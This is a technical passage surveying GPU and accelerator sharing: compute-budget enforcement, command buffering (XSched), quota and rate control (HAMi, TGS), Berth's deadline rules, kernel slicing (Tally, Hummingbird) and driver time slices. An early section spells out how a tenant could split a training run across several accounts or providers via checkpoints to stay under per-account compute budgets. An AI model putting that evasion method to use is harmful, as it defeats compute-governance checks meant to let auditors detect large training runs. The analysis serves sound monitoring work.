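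A closer estimate usually depends on information from the job itself. The log of Google's 48-chip run showed about 43 trillion operations per second per chip, but a tenant controls the training program that writes such a log and could make it record a lower number. Capping the operations counted by the hardware would avoid this problem, but it needs support in the chip.

### Splitting a job to evade a budget

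A total budget also has to cover everything the tenant runs. ASI sets its quotas per tenant, which works well inside one company because the company can tell its departments apart. A public cloud provider may know only an account's name and means of payment, so it may not be able to tell whether several accounts belong to the same tenant.

Suppose each account may use 10^21 operations, and a tenant wants to run the 24-hour training job, which needs 2.2 × 10^21. The tenant opens three accounts, perhaps with three providers. The first account trains the model for eight hours and saves a checkpoint. The second loads the checkpoint and continues for another eight hours, and the third finishes the run. Each account performs about 7.4 × 10^20 operations, so no scheduler would evict the job for exceeding its budget. Checkpoints, which let an evicted job resume with little lost work, also make this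 evasion easy. Training software can often load a checkpoint onto a different number or arrangement of chips, so the providers don't need identical clusters.

Running the parts at the same time is harder because they have to exchange data constantly, but it is possible. Barham and colleagues trained a model with 136 billion parameters on two islands of TPUs connected by a data-centre network, and reached about 97% of the speed of a single island with the same total number of chips. Connections between different providers would probably be slower, but a tenant willing to run the parts one after another doesn't need such fast connections.

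To enforce the total across providers, someone has to identify which accounts have the same owner, including accounts held through different companies, then convert every provider's usage records to the same unit and add them up. If one provider doesn't take part, the sum is only a minimum for actual use. A budget for a single project is harder to enforce because the records also have to show which jobs belong to that project, for example by including the checkpoint each job loaded. A tenant can still avoid detection by borrowing the identity of someone with no visible connection to them.

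The *TRACE artifact* contains code and specifications from a study of how far measurements from data centres let an auditor detect large training runs, rule them out, or attribute them to someone. The study concerns monitored clusters, so if a tenant moves a 24-hour run to an unmonitored cluster after sixteen hours, the auditor has records of only those sixteen hours.

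## Holding commands back before launch

A cluster scheduler can take a GPU away from a job within about a minute, which is far too slow for a chat service that has to answer in milliseconds. To act that quickly, software has to control individual commands, which an interception layer can do. If the layer holds back most of a job's commands, it can pause the job by not launching any more of them.

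### How XSched buffers commands

XSched works this way on GPUs, NPUs and several other kinds of chip. It consists of three libraries, which the operator preloads into each application's process, and a daemon (a background program) that serves the whole machine. The application needs no changes. When it calls the vendor's driver to launch a kernel, one of the libraries, the shim, catches the call and puts the command into a queue that XSched manages.

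Each of these queues has a buffer of pending commands, a list of the commands in flight, and a worker thread that moves commands from the buffer to the hardware queue. The operator sets a threshold for the number in flight. With a threshold of eight, the worker launches eight commands, waits until four have finished, launches four more, and so on. This keeps the accelerator busy while the host still holds the rest of the job, which may be hundreds of commands. If the application waits for a command still in the buffer, the library blocks it until the worker has launched the command and the accelerator has finished it, so the only effect on the application is the delay.

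The daemon decides which queues may launch commands. An agent in each process sends it a short message when a queue gains work or runs out, and the daemon replies with an order to suspend or resume particular queues. The commands themselves go straight from the application's process to the accelerator, so the daemon doesn't slow down every launch.

An operator can set priorities and shares with a command-line tool, but an application can also set its own through an API call. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious tenant could also bypass the libraries, so XSched can enforce priorities and shares only on tenants that cooperate.

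Supporting a new chip takes little work if XSched only has to withhold commands. Shen and colleagues needed 214 to 841 lines of code for each vendor's software platform.

### The cost of launching one command at a time

With a threshold of one, a suspended job would stop as soon as its current command finished, which is the soonest that withholding commands can stop it. The host would launch a command, wait for the accelerator to report that the command had finished, and then launch the next. But the accelerator would sit idle while the report reached the host and the next launch came back through the driver. Programs normally avoid this idle time by launching the next commands while the current one is still running.

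Launching one command at a time slows jobs by a larger percentage as chips get faster. Suppose it leaves a gap of 10 microseconds between kernels. A job made of 40-microsecond kernels then takes 25% longer. On a chip twice as fast, the kernels take 20 microseconds and the same gap adds 50%. Shen and colleagues measured slowdowns of between 8.2% and 151.3% on ten accelerators. When they ran a set of neural networks and scientific programs on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, the slowdown was about three times as large on the RTX 3080 as on the older GTX 1060.

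Keeping a few commands in flight removes most of this overhead. With thresholds between 2 and 16, XSched's pacing slowed jobs by at most 3.4% on any of the ten chips. The worker threads usually used less than 5% of one processor core, but this reached 18.3% with Huawei's Ascend 910b, whose driver keeps the processor busy checking whether commands have finished.

### Priorities and shares in a few lines

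XSched's fixed-priority policy runs whenever a queue gains work or runs out of it:

```
ready = queues that have work
top = highest priority among ready
for each queue in ready:
    if priority(queue) == top: resume(queue)
    else: suspend(queue)
```

The bandwidth-partition policy gives each queue turns in proportion to its share. It runs when the current turn ends:

```
next = next queue in rotation that has work
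suspend(current)
resume(next)
set timer for share(next) × quantum
```

With a quantum of 20 milliseconds and shares of 75% and 25%, the turns last 15 and 5 milliseconds. This method resembles the round-robin scheduling built into many GPUs, but it lets the operator choose the shares and also works on chips that have no time slices.

Strict priority can make lower-priority work fall behind. In the video-conferencing test on an Intel NPU, the background-replacement task needed to process 25 frames a second, and the speech-to-text task needed 0.8 seconds of work every three seconds. Under the NPU's own scheduler, the 99th percentile of the time between frames was 880 milliseconds. Shen and colleagues first gave the video task a higher priority, which steadied the picture, but the speech task fell behind and lost some of the text. Their next policy favoured the video unless the speech task was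 about to miss its three-second deadline. With this policy, the 99th percentile fell to 95 milliseconds and no text was lost.

### Tests on ten accelerators

Shen and colleagues tested the fixed-priority and bandwidth-partition policies on four GPUs, three NPUs, two image-processing chips and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. On each device, they ran two processes that did the same task. On the GPUs and NPUs, both ran ResNet-152, an image-recognition network.

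In the priority test, the foreground process sent work at a fifth of the highest rate the chip could handle, and the background process sent as much as it could. Under the chips' own schedulers, the foreground process's 99th-percentile latency was 1.60 to 2.19 times its latency when running alone. With XSched, the ratio was 1.02 to 1.30.

Some of this improvement came from stopping commands after launch. Shen and colleagues used the strongest form of preemption they had built for each chip, and on three of the ten, XSched could also stop commands it had already launched, for example through code inserted into the kernels. The foreground's latency rose least on these three chips, by 1.9% to 5.4%. On the other seven, XSched only withheld pending commands, and latency rose by 7.3% to 29.6%. The results on these seven are a fairer measure of what a buffer can do alone, and they are still much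 better than those of the built-in schedulers.

In the other test, both processes sent as much work as they could, and XSched allotted 75% of the time to the foreground. Dividing the chip this way reduced its total throughput by 1.5% on average. On nine of the chips, the foreground ran at 71% to 76% of its solo speed and the background at 23% to 28%. On NVIDIA's DLA, an NPU for embedded systems, they ran at 68% and 30%. Shen and colleagues do not explain why the DLA's results were further from the intended split.

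Another test used Triton, a server program that runs AI models for many clients and has its own priority setting. When two language models shared a GPU, the urgent model's 99th-percentile latency was 1.53 times what it was when the model ran alone. Turning on Triton's setting lowered this only to 1.51 times, while XSched lowered it to 1.07 times. Triton's setting probably affects only the order in which Triton starts requests, so it can't help once the other model's kernels have been launched.

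The other test used two machines on which an NPU and a GPU share memory and a power supply. Shen and colleagues ran an urgent task and a background task on the NPU, and another background task on the GPU. When XSched scheduled only the NPU, the urgent task's 99th-percentile latency was 1.67 times as high as when it ran alone on one machine, and 1.55 times as high on the other. When XSched also held back the GPU's commands, these figures fell to 1.18 and 1.09. The GPU task had been slowing the NPU by using up memory bandwidth. A daemon on the host can prevent this because it controls both chips, whereas the scheduler inside each chip controls only that chip's queues.

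### How long urgent work can wait

The number and length of the commands in flight limit what a layer of this kind can promise. Let N be the largest number of commands in flight and T the longest time that one of them takes, and suppose that the accelerator runs them one at a time. When the host suspends a job, up to N of its commands still have to run. Urgent work may therefore have to wait for

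N × T

Measurements by Shen and colleagues are consistent with this. They suspended a job of 0.5-millisecond commands on two NVIDIA GPUs and an Intel NPU, with XSched using only its buffer and a threshold of eight. The 99th-percentile time until the job stopped was about 8T, or 4 milliseconds, on all three. If several background jobs have their own hardware queues, urgent work may have to wait for all of their commands in flight, so N has to count the commands from all the jobs together.

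The same product limits the error in a quota. Suppose a tenant may use half of the accelerator's time in each window of length W. The layer adds up the tenant's running time and suspends the tenant when it has used its half. Up to N commands then still run, so the tenant exceeds its quota by at most N × T. As a fraction of the window, this is

N × T / W

If the layer deducts the excess from the tenant's next allowance, the overruns don't accumulate, and the possible error over ten windows is a tenth as large. For N = 8, the limits are:

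| | T = 0.5 ms | T = 200 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for urgent work | 4 ms | 1.6 s |
| Quota error over 1 second | 0.4% of the window | no useful limit |
| Quota error over 10 seconds | 0.04% | 16% |
| Quota error over 1 hour | 0.0001% | 0.04% |

An operator who has promised to start chat requests within 10 milliseconds can keep that promise if the training job's kernels last half a millisecond. If they last 200 milliseconds, the wait can reach 1.6 seconds. Lowering the threshold to one would still leave a wait of up to 200 milliseconds. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) reports such a case on AMD's MI300X, a data-centre GPU, where a test command waited 180 milliseconds behind a single low-priority kernel that lasted 200 milliseconds.

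Withholding commands can therefore enforce an average share as long as every kernel ends, but it can enforce a priority only if the kernels are also short. Even with 200-millisecond kernels, an hourly quota is accurate enough for almost any purpose. A compute budget in device-hours is just as easy to enforce. Once the tenant has used up the budget, the layer can withhold all of its commands, and the tenant exceeds the budget by at most 1.6 seconds on each device. But if a kernel never ends, T has no limit, and withholding commands cannot enforce a quota, a priority or a budget.

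Operators don't always control the length of a command. A CUDA graph lets the host launch many kernels together, and some NPUs run a whole model as one command. Shen and colleagues note that their buffer can't preempt such a task partway through unless developers first split it into smaller commands.

The quota limit also depends on deducting overruns, a step missing from Shen and colleagues' published bandwidth-partition pseudocode. Suppose two tenants take turns of 10 milliseconds each. The first has eight half-millisecond kernels in flight when each of its turns ends, and the second has only very short ones. The first tenant's kernels then run for up to 4 milliseconds of the second tenant's turn. The first tenant can therefore get 14 of every 20 milliseconds, or 70% of the accelerator instead of half, and the imbalance doesn't shrink over a longer window. The 75/25 test was unlikely to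 reveal this problem, because both processes ran the same task and their overruns probably cancelled out.

### vCUDA's quotas and TGS's rate control

Some interception layers limit how fast a job may launch commands, rather than pausing it when urgent work arrives. GaiaGPU, a system for sharing GPUs between containers, does this with a component called vCUDA, which gives each container a fixed quota. *Kubernetes GPUSharing*, a proof-of-concept project, uses GaiaGPU's software to let a user request, say, a third of a GPU. *nv resource controller*, also based on GaiaGPU, preloads a library into the application and runs a separate monitor program to keep the application's use of the SMs within the limit.

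HAMi-core is another layer that enforces quotas, and HAMi's documentation places it between the CUDA runtime and the CUDA driver. VG and PS (2025), in *GPU-Virt-Bench*, describe how it throttles computation with a "token bucket". A launch uses up tokens and has to wait if there are too few. The bucket refills at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum:

tokens = min(maximum, tokens + rate × time since the last refill)

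HAMi-core also reads GPU utilization from the driver, by default every 100 milliseconds, and uses it to enforce the quota. It can therefore correct an average share over several seconds, but it can't react in time for a request that has to finish within 10 milliseconds.

A fixed quota also wastes capacity when its owner is idle. *Transparent GPU Sharing in Container Clouds for Deep Learning Workloads* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents TGS, a system that adjusts the rate instead. It protects production jobs and gives opportunistic jobs only the capacity left over. Kernels that the production job launched earlier may still be running when it has none waiting, so Wu and colleagues reject the rule of launching opportunistic kernels whenever the production job's queue is empty. They also distrust the utilisation figure that GPU drivers report. A GPU has several types of compute unit, so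 the figure can show spare capacity while the units that both jobs need are all busy.

TGS detects interference by measuring how fast the production job launches kernels. Many of a training job's kernels depend on the results of earlier ones, so if the opportunistic job slows the GPU down, the production job launches its kernels more slowly too. TGS first measures the production job's launch rate without the opportunistic job. It then starts the opportunistic job at a low rate and keeps multiplying that rate until the production job slows down. After that, as in internet congestion control, it raises the opportunistic rate in small steps while the production job is unaffected and cuts it by a fixed factor when the production job slows. If the production job slows sharply, TGS stops the opportunistic job and begins again.

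When Wu and colleagues tested jobs that fit in memory together, production jobs lost 5% to 10.8% of their speed. The network that lost 10.8% had run at only 57% of its solo speed when it shared the GPU without control.

Shen and colleagues compared vCUDA, TGS and XSched on an NVIDIA GV100 GPU, running a production job in one container and an opportunistic job in another. They first measured how much of the GPU each production job needed and set vCUDA's quotas to provide it. With vCUDA, a production training job still lost 15.1% of its performance, and a production job that answered requests for financial calculations lost 80.0%. Such losses are to be expected when a quota is used in place of a priority. The financial job may have received its share on average, but its requests still had to wait behind the other job's kernels.

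The same financial job lost 70.0% of its performance under TGS. When two training jobs shared the GPU, TGS gave the opportunistic one only 7.3% of it, compared with 20.0% under XSched. XSched kept the production jobs' losses to about 1%.

This comparison comes from the XSched paper, and it favored XSched. Wu and colleagues designed TGS for training, and their proof that its rates settle assumes that jobs behave steadily, so TGS was not meant for the financial job. On the GV100, XSched could also stop kernels that it had already launched. A test on AMD's MI50 is better evidence about buffering, because XSched could only withhold commands there. It reduced the production training job's performance by 4.1% and the financial job's by 0.4%.

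### Berth and deadlines

Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Berth* that an interception layer can protect latency targets without any new way to interrupt kernels, because the GPU's round-robin scheduler already interrupts them. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, they launched a tiny kernel while another process ran 61-millisecond kernels. The tiny kernel finished in 0.27 milliseconds at the median and 2.26 milliseconds at worst, because the GPU switched away from the other process when its time slice of about 2 milliseconds ended.

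A longer request does badly under this scheduler, though. While a training job has work queued, the GPU gives it every other slice and any moment when the request has no kernel ready. If the training job has nothing queued, the request gets the whole GPU, and Berth arranges this by controlling when the training job may launch work.

Berth's shim holds back all launches from "best-effort" jobs, such as training, while an urgent request is in progress and for half a millisecond afterwards. At other times, it holds back a best-effort launch if more than 1 millisecond of best-effort work is already queued. It predicts how long the work will take using a recording of about 12 seconds of the job running alone. XSched instead limits the number of commands in flight. If Berth's predictions are right, at most 1 millisecond of best-effort work plus one kernel is queued when an urgent request arrives.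 With half-millisecond kernels, that is 1.5 milliseconds of work, compared with 4 milliseconds for XSched with eight commands in flight.

Berth needs both rules when load is high or targets are tight. The first protects a request in progress, and the second stops a backlog from building up before the next request. When either rule was dropped in these conditions, the share of requests that met their target fell by 23 to 69 percentage points for the worst-served service.

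A kernel that is already running may still be long, so Berth also shortens the best-effort job's time slice from about 2 milliseconds to 0.5. Let f be the 1-millisecond limit on queued work, k the job's longest kernel, n the number of turns the job gets during a request, s the length of a slice and c the time for a switch. The request then finishes later than it would alone by at most

min(f + k, n × s) + n × c

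Suppose the job runs 62.8-millisecond matrix multiplications and gets four turns during a request, and each switch takes 0.2 milliseconds. The request is then delayed by up to 9 milliseconds with the default slice and up to 2.8 with the shorter one. An image-recognition request in the Berth tests took 5.3 milliseconds when it ran alone and had a target of 15, so a 9-millisecond delay would leave it less than 1 millisecond to spare.

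Khodabandehlou and colleagues tested 31 combinations of urgent services and best-effort jobs, with latency targets mostly taken from MLPerf, a standard benchmark suite. With Berth, 95.8% of requests met their targets on average, compared with 97.9% when each service had the GPU to itself, and the best-effort jobs ran at 48% of their solo speed. With ordinary time slicing, the best-effort jobs ran at 51% of their solo speed, but only 48.9% of requests met their targets. With TGS, 84.9% of requests met their targets, but the best-effort jobs ran at only 9% of their solo speed. Shen and colleagues had also found that TGS left little for the best-effort job. Both teams were comparing TGS with their own systems, but their agreement suggests the weakness is real.

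They also ran XSched, with only its buffer and a threshold of two. On the 27 combinations it could run, XSched met 81.9% of targets and Berth met 95.5%, while best-effort jobs kept 48% of their speed under both. Khodabandehlou and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to XSched deciding command by command, which lets best-effort work resume in the short gaps between launches within a request. Berth treats the request as in progress until the program waits for its result.

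Language-model services need a different rule because they produce tokens almost without pause. If Berth held back training during every step, training would run at no more than 5% of its solo speed. Berth instead estimates the time left before the current step is due and lets training launch work while there is enough. In tests with a target of 25 milliseconds per token and no other kind of urgent service, at least 99.8% of each service's requests met their targets, and training jobs kept 17% to 38% of their speed.

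Berth does less well when targets are very tight or more than one best-effort job is running. When targets were halved, the worst-served service met 77.5% of them. When a training job and a matrix-multiplication job ran together in the background, the image-recognition service met 81.1% of its targets. Berth also relies on one operator to start every tenant's program with the shim in place, so it is not presented as a defense against hostile tenants.

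Berth's results with long kernels depend on the chip's own preemption. When the image-recognition service ran alongside the 62.8-millisecond matrix multiplications, it met 66.4% of its targets with Berth's launch rules alone, no better than the 67.0% under ordinary time slicing. Adding the shorter slice raised this to 95.1%. Some real training programs have even longer commands. When Khodabandehlou and colleagues compiled a language-model training job into CUDA graphs, one graph took 382 milliseconds, and the host could only launch it whole or hold it back. The GPU could still interrupt it at the end of each slice. A TPU can't interrupt a running kernel, so an urgent request that arrived just after such a command started would have to wait the full 382 milliseconds.

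## Making running programs give way

An interception layer can't recall a kernel it has launched. On a chip with no interrupt that the operator can use, a running kernel will stop early only if its own code makes it stop. Few tenants would write such code, so researchers have built software that adds it automatically. This requires a chip that runs general programs, such as a GPU. NVIDIA's DLA doesn't run them, so the host can only withhold commands from it.

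The idea goes back to EffiSha and FLEP, two research systems that rewrote GPU kernels so that other work could preempt them. *Tally* (Zhao, Jayarajan and Pekhimenko, 2025) points out that EffiSha needs the application's source code, which a cloud operator rarely has. Newer systems start from compiled code instead. Some insert a check at the start of each kernel, and others split kernels into pieces.

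### A check at the start of each kernel

XSched can add a few instructions to the start of every kernel, which then behaves like this:

```
if stop_flag is set:
    record this kernel's number
    exit
run the original kernel
```

Each hardware queue has its own flag in GPU memory. To suspend a job, the host sets the flag. The job's queued kernels still start one after another, but each reads the flag, records its number and exits, so the queue soon empties. To resume the job, the host clears the flag and relaunches the kernels whose numbers were recorded. Those kernels exited before doing any work, so relaunching them doesn't change the job's results.

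XSched inserts the check into the compiled kernel while the application is running. It replaces the kernel's first instruction with a jump to a helper routine, which calls the check, runs the replaced instruction and jumps back to the second one. EffiSha and FLEP needed a kernel's source code or its PTX, an intermediate assembly language that NVIDIA's tools turn into machine code. XSched needs neither, so it also works on cuBLAS and cuDNN, NVIDIA's closed libraries for matrix and neural-network operations. But it relies on hidden CUDA functions to reach the GPU's instruction memory, so a driver update could break it. It also needs separate code for each GPU generation, between 99 and 189 lines for the three that Shen and colleagues supported.

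When XSched suspended a job with eight 0.5-millisecond kernels in flight, the check cut the wait from about eight kernel lengths to about one on both the GV100 and the K40m, an older NVIDIA GPU that has no suitable interrupt. In a separate test of overhead, the check raised XSched's slowdown of a neural network from 0.8% to 2.9% on the GV100 and from 0.7% to 4.7% on the K40m. Reading the flag accounts for most of the extra time, and it takes longer on the K40m because that GPU has slower memory.

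The remaining wait is for the kernel that is already running. It reads the flag only when it starts, so it runs to the end, however long that takes.

Every thread in a kernel runs the check, but the threads of a large kernel don't all start together. If the host set the flag partway through, later threads could exit after earlier ones had done their work, leaving the kernel half finished. Shen and colleagues report that the running kernel completes, so XSched presumably prevents this, but their pseudocode doesn't show how.

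Frequent stops also waste time on kernels that start, exit and have to be launched again. In *Hummingbird*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this waste in REEF, an earlier system in which queued kernels also check a flag and exit. On an A100, they ran a chat model that received requests in realistic bursts, while a second model summarised conversations in the background. Evicting and relaunching kernels wasted 23.4% of the background model's computation. REEF limits the waste by allowing only four kernels in the queue, but the short queue used another 6.8% of the GPU's cycles. Hu and colleagues were comparing REEF with their own system. A job that has to stop only a few times a minute would lose much less.

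### Which kernels can start again

The host could avoid waiting for the running kernel by killing it and starting it again later. This is safe only if the kernel is idempotent, which means that running it again on the same data gives the same result. A kernel that computes `c[i] = a[i] + b[i]` is idempotent because it never changes its inputs. This one is not:

```
old = weight[i]
weight[i] = old - 0.1
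```

Training jobs commonly update a model's weights in place, so restarting a killed kernel can corrupt them. Suppose every weight is 1.0 and the host kills the kernel after it has lowered half of them to 0.9. When the kernel restarts, it lowers those weights again, to 0.8, and lowers the rest to 0.9. Half of the weights are now wrong, and nothing reports an error.

XSched can kill running kernels on some newer NVIDIA GPUs by using an interrupt meant for debugging. On the GV100, XSched's strongest form of preemption stopped the job of 0.5-millisecond kernels within 32 microseconds in 99% of cases. But NVIDIA provides no way to resume a killed kernel where it stopped, so XSched has to restart it from the beginning and kills only idempotent kernels. Shen and colleagues identified these by hand, which is practical for a few known programs but not for a cloud where tenants bring their own. They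 plan to add a published method that checks idempotence when a kernel is launched.

Even a kernel that can safely restart may never finish. If urgent requests arrive every 100 milliseconds and each one kills the background job, a 200-millisecond kernel will start over indefinitely. The job uses device-hours without making progress, and those hours would still have to count against a compute budget.

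### Slices and worker loops

A kernel that can pause partway and keep its progress avoids both problems. A GPU kernel's threads are grouped into thread blocks, which can run in any order under the standard programming model, so the kernel can stop after some blocks have finished and run the others later.

Blocks are also much shorter than the longest kernels. Hu and colleagues measured blocks from a range of models, in training and use, and found that 99.999% finished within 400 microseconds. The kernels of one language model, Llama-8B, lasted between 5 microseconds and 7.49 milliseconds. Zhao and colleagues estimated that urgent work would wait about 10 milliseconds for a job training Whisper, a speech-recognition model, if the job could stop only between kernels, and about 0.3 milliseconds if it could stop between blocks. A request to BERT, a small language model, took 3.93 milliseconds,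 so waiting for a kernel could more than triple its response time.

Zhao and colleagues' system, Tally, can stop a kernel between blocks in two ways. One is slicing, which replaces one launch with several smaller ones. Suppose a kernel has 16 blocks, numbered 0 to 15, and Tally cuts it into four slices of four. Each block uses its number to find its share of the data. But the GPU numbers the blocks of every launch from 0, so without a correction, all four slices would process the data for blocks 0 to 3. Tally rewrites the kernel to accept an offset and add it to the block number. The third slice has an offset of 8, so it does the work of blocks 8 to 11. The scheduler launches one slice at a time and can switch to urgent work after any of them.

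The other way is to launch the kernel once, with a small number of workers that take blocks from a shared list:

```
repeat:
    if stop_flag is set: exit
    b = take the next number from the shared counter
    if b is past the last block: exit
    do the work of block b
```

Suppose two workers are running a kernel with 16 blocks, and the host sets the flag while they are on blocks 6 and 7. They finish those blocks, read the flag and exit. The counter is now at 8, so when Tally relaunches the kernel, the workers carry on from block 8. They don't repeat any blocks, so the kernel doesn't have to be idempotent.

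Putting a kernel inside a loop can make it hang. The threads of a block often have to wait for each other at a barrier, and some threads may return before they reach it. In the loop version, a thread that returns goes to a new barrier at the end of the loop while other threads may still be waiting at the original one, which can leave the block stuck forever. Tally avoids this by first sending every barrier and every return to one common barrier. If all the threads there have returned, the block is finished. Otherwise, the threads that came from an original barrier go back to where they were, and those that have returned wait.

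### How Tally chooses between them

Slicing needs extra launches, while the worker loop adds extra instructions and waiting, so the better choice depends on the kernel. Tally tests several slice sizes and numbers of workers for each background kernel while the job runs. For each one, it estimates the turnaround latency, which is how long the kernel takes to release the GPU. For slices, this is the time that one slice takes. For workers, Tally estimates the time one block takes:

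turnaround latency = kernel time × number of workers / number of blocks

Suppose a kernel has 10,000 blocks. With 200 workers it takes 2 milliseconds, for a turnaround latency of 0.04 milliseconds. With 100 workers it takes 3 milliseconds, for a turnaround latency of 0.03 milliseconds. Tally's default limit is 0.0316 milliseconds, so it would reject 200 workers and accept 100, even though the kernel runs more slowly with 100. Tally chooses the fastest setting that meets the limit. It averages about ten runs for each setting and reuses the results, so this testing usually ends within minutes.

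The limit is only a target, because a kernel can't stop until its current blocks finish. The estimate for Whisper is 0.3 milliseconds, about ten times the default limit. The formula also gives an average, so a kernel with a few very long blocks can take longer to stop than Tally's estimate.

Zhao and colleagues paired six inference services with six training jobs on an A100, with each service busy half the time. Tally increased the services' 99th-percentile latency by 7.2% on average and by 23% in the worst case. The average increase was 188.9% under TGS, which only adjusts how fast the training job launches kernels, and 252.3% under the GPU's ordinary time slicing. Tally's total throughput, counting both jobs, was about 80% of TGS's.

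A further test separated the effect of rewriting kernels from that of giving the service priority. With priority alone, a BERT service's 99th-percentile latency rose by only 8.0% alongside ResNet-50 training but could reach ten times its normal level alongside jobs such as Whisper training. With rewritten kernels, the average increase across all six training jobs was 4.0%. The difference comes from how long the kernels run. In ResNet-50 training, 99.3% of kernels finished in under 0.1 milliseconds, while 5.6% of Whisper's lasted longer than an entire BERT request. An operator whose tenants run only short kernels would therefore gain little from rewriting them.

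This improvement slows background jobs. Their rewritten kernels took 25% longer on average, and Tally runs them only when the urgent service is idle. When the service was idle 10% of the time, the combined throughput of the service and a background job was 1.19 times that of one job running alone, compared with 1.65 times under TGS.

### Smaller costs with larger slices

Hummingbird, the system that Hu and colleagues built, also slices kernels by adding an offset, but it chooses the slice size differently. A slice with too few blocks leaves SMs idle without finishing any sooner. Hummingbird therefore starts with the number of blocks that just fills the GPU:

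blocks per slice = number of SMs × occupancy × threads per SM / threads per block

Occupancy is the fraction of an SM's threads that the kernel can use at once, which depends on how much of the SM's memory each block needs. Suppose a GPU has 100 SMs with room for 2,048 threads each, and a kernel has 256 threads per block and an occupancy of 50%. A full slice contains 100 × 0.5 × (2,048 / 256) = 400 blocks, so a kernel with 4,096 blocks needs 11 slices. If the blocks are competing for memory bandwidth, a smaller slice can finish sooner, so Hummingbird reduces the slice size until the slice's running time stops falling.

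The slices took 77 microseconds on average, and urgent work waited an average of 139 microseconds. Hummingbird keeps the wait short by having at most one slice on the GPU at a time. Checking that each slice had finished before launching the next would leave a gap of more than 10 microseconds, so Hummingbird predicts when the slice will end and times the next launch to match. It also goes back to launching whole kernels when it predicts that the GPU will be free for a while. With these measures, slicing slowed the background job by only 1.3%. This isn't directly comparable with Tally's 25%, an average over individual kernels, but it suggests that most of the slowdown from slicing is avoidable.

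Cutting kernels into pieces helps most when the kernels are long. The table shows the longest wait for urgent work if a background job has eight kernels in flight and no block lasts more than 0.4 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time needed to signal the GPU.

| | 0.5 ms kernels | 200 ms kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding launches | 4 ms | 1.6 s |
| Check at the start of each kernel | 0.5 ms | 200 ms |
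| Worker loop that pauses between blocks | 0.4 ms | 0.4 ms |

These waits also limit how far a tenant can exceed its quota. With 200-millisecond kernels, a tenant could overrun a one-second window by 20% with a check at the start and by 0.04% with a worker loop. But Hu and colleagues note that the programmer decides how long a block runs. Neither method can stop a block that loops forever.

### Whether slicing changes the results

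In *Performance Isolation and Semantic Determinism in Efficient GPU Spatial Sharing* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues object that slicing can change what a kernel computes. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, the 16-bit format that many AI models use can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. If a kernel adds 1 to 2,048, the result rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 changes nothing. If it adds the two 1s first, the total is 2,050. Yang and colleagues argue that systems that resize kernels to fit the available part of a GPU also change the order of additions, so the results depend on what other tenants are doing.

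They tested this on the last two steps that a language model uses to choose its next token, a matrix multiplication and a function that turns scores into probabilities. When these steps ran alone on the GPU, the results were always identical. When other work shared the GPU and the kernels were sliced to adapt to it, the top-ranked token changed in 4 of 100 trials. It never changed under DetShare, their own system, which leaves kernels whole and moves jobs between differently sized shares of the GPU.

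One changed token can change the rest of an answer. Even if the new answer is no worse, a tenant may need to reproduce its results exactly. Yang and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs, can slow down if the model behaves differently when generating those outputs than it does during training.

Zhao and colleagues take the opposite view of slicing. They argue that dividing a kernel's blocks among several launches should preserve what the kernel does, because the blocks are independent. This seems right in most cases for the kind of slicing Tally uses. The offset gives each block the same data and number of threads as before, so additions within a block can happen in the same order. If several blocks add to one shared total, slicing can change the order of those additions, but the GPU doesn't guarantee that order for an unsliced kernel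 either.

The objection is stronger against systems that change how a kernel divides its arithmetic among blocks. Yang and colleagues name Kernelet, µShare and LithOS as examples of slicing, but not Tally. Their evidence is four changed tokens in a small test they designed. An operator could check a slicer by running the tenants' kernels both whole and sliced and comparing the outputs bit by bit.

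### Control over the code

Inserted checks and slicing both work only if the operator can read a tenant's GPU code, rewrite it and make sure the rewritten version is the one that runs.

Tally and Hummingbird rewrite PTX, which they can't obtain for cuBLAS and cuDNN, so they replace kernels from these libraries with equivalents from CUTLASS, an open-source NVIDIA library. Zhao and colleagues say that the replacements perform similarly. But when Khodabandehlou and colleagues tested the released version of Tally, only 24.5% of requests met their latency targets. Tally comes with its own build of the AI framework PyTorch, which lacks cuDNN, and most of the services were too slow to keep up with their requests even when they ran alone. The result is therefore weak evidence about slicing, but it shows how much performance an operator can lose by replacing a tenant's libraries. Khodabandehlou and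 colleagues argue that operators who have to run tenants' software unmodified can't use such systems.

Some kernels can't be split even when their code is available. In a cooperative kernel, blocks wait for each other, so they all have to be on the GPU at once. If Tally launched only some of them, they could wait forever for the rest, so it runs these kernels whole. None of the programs that Zhao and colleagues tested used cooperative kernels. Hummingbird also doesn't split persistent kernels, which stay on the GPU and keep fetching new work. Urgent work then has to wait for the entire kernel to finish.

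A cooperative tenant's code is easy to control, but a hostile tenant can write kernels that resist rewriting or try to launch the original versions. A tenant who bypasses XSched's libraries can launch kernels that never check the flag. If the tenant has no other route to the GPU, Tally is harder to evade, because it sends kernels to a separate server process that rewrites and launches them.

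## Setting time slices in the driver

A GPU shared by several processes already interrupts running kernels many times a second when it switches between contexts. The privileged driver can't detect individual kernel launches, but it sets the list of contexts the GPU runs and the length of each context's time slice. By changing these settings, the driver can stop a kernel without requiring changes to its code.

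### From the runlist to the switch

Liu, Qiao and colleagues describe in *Breaking the Tradeoff* how NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs switch between time-slice groups. The driver sends the runlist of groups to a controller inside the GPU that runs closed firmware, and the firmware sets up the hardware scheduler. The scheduler runs one group's kernels until the slice ends, when a hardware timer raises an interrupt. The GPU then saves the group's registers, shared memory and program counters to its own memory and loads those of the next group. When the first group's turn comes again, its kernels resume where they stopped instead of restarting, so they don't have to be idempotent.

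The amount of saved state gives a rough estimate of the time a switch takes. An A100 with 40 GB of memory has 108 SMs, each with 256 KB of registers and 164 KB of shared memory, or about 44 MB in all. Its memory can move 1.5 TB a second, so saving one context and loading another takes about

2 × 44 MB / 1.5 TB/s ≈ 59 microseconds

The tenant's data stays in GPU memory during the switch, so a process with 30 GB of model weights switches about as quickly as one with 1 GB.

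Switches take longer on small chips. Wang and colleagues measured them on two of NVIDIA's embedded boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and the Jetson Orin Nano, by running several copies of a program at once and timing how much longer they took than they would have one after another. For example, if four copies of a 10-millisecond kernel take 48 milliseconds instead of 40, switching has added 20%. With 1-millisecond slices, that is 200 microseconds per switch. Both boards averaged a little more than 200 microseconds.

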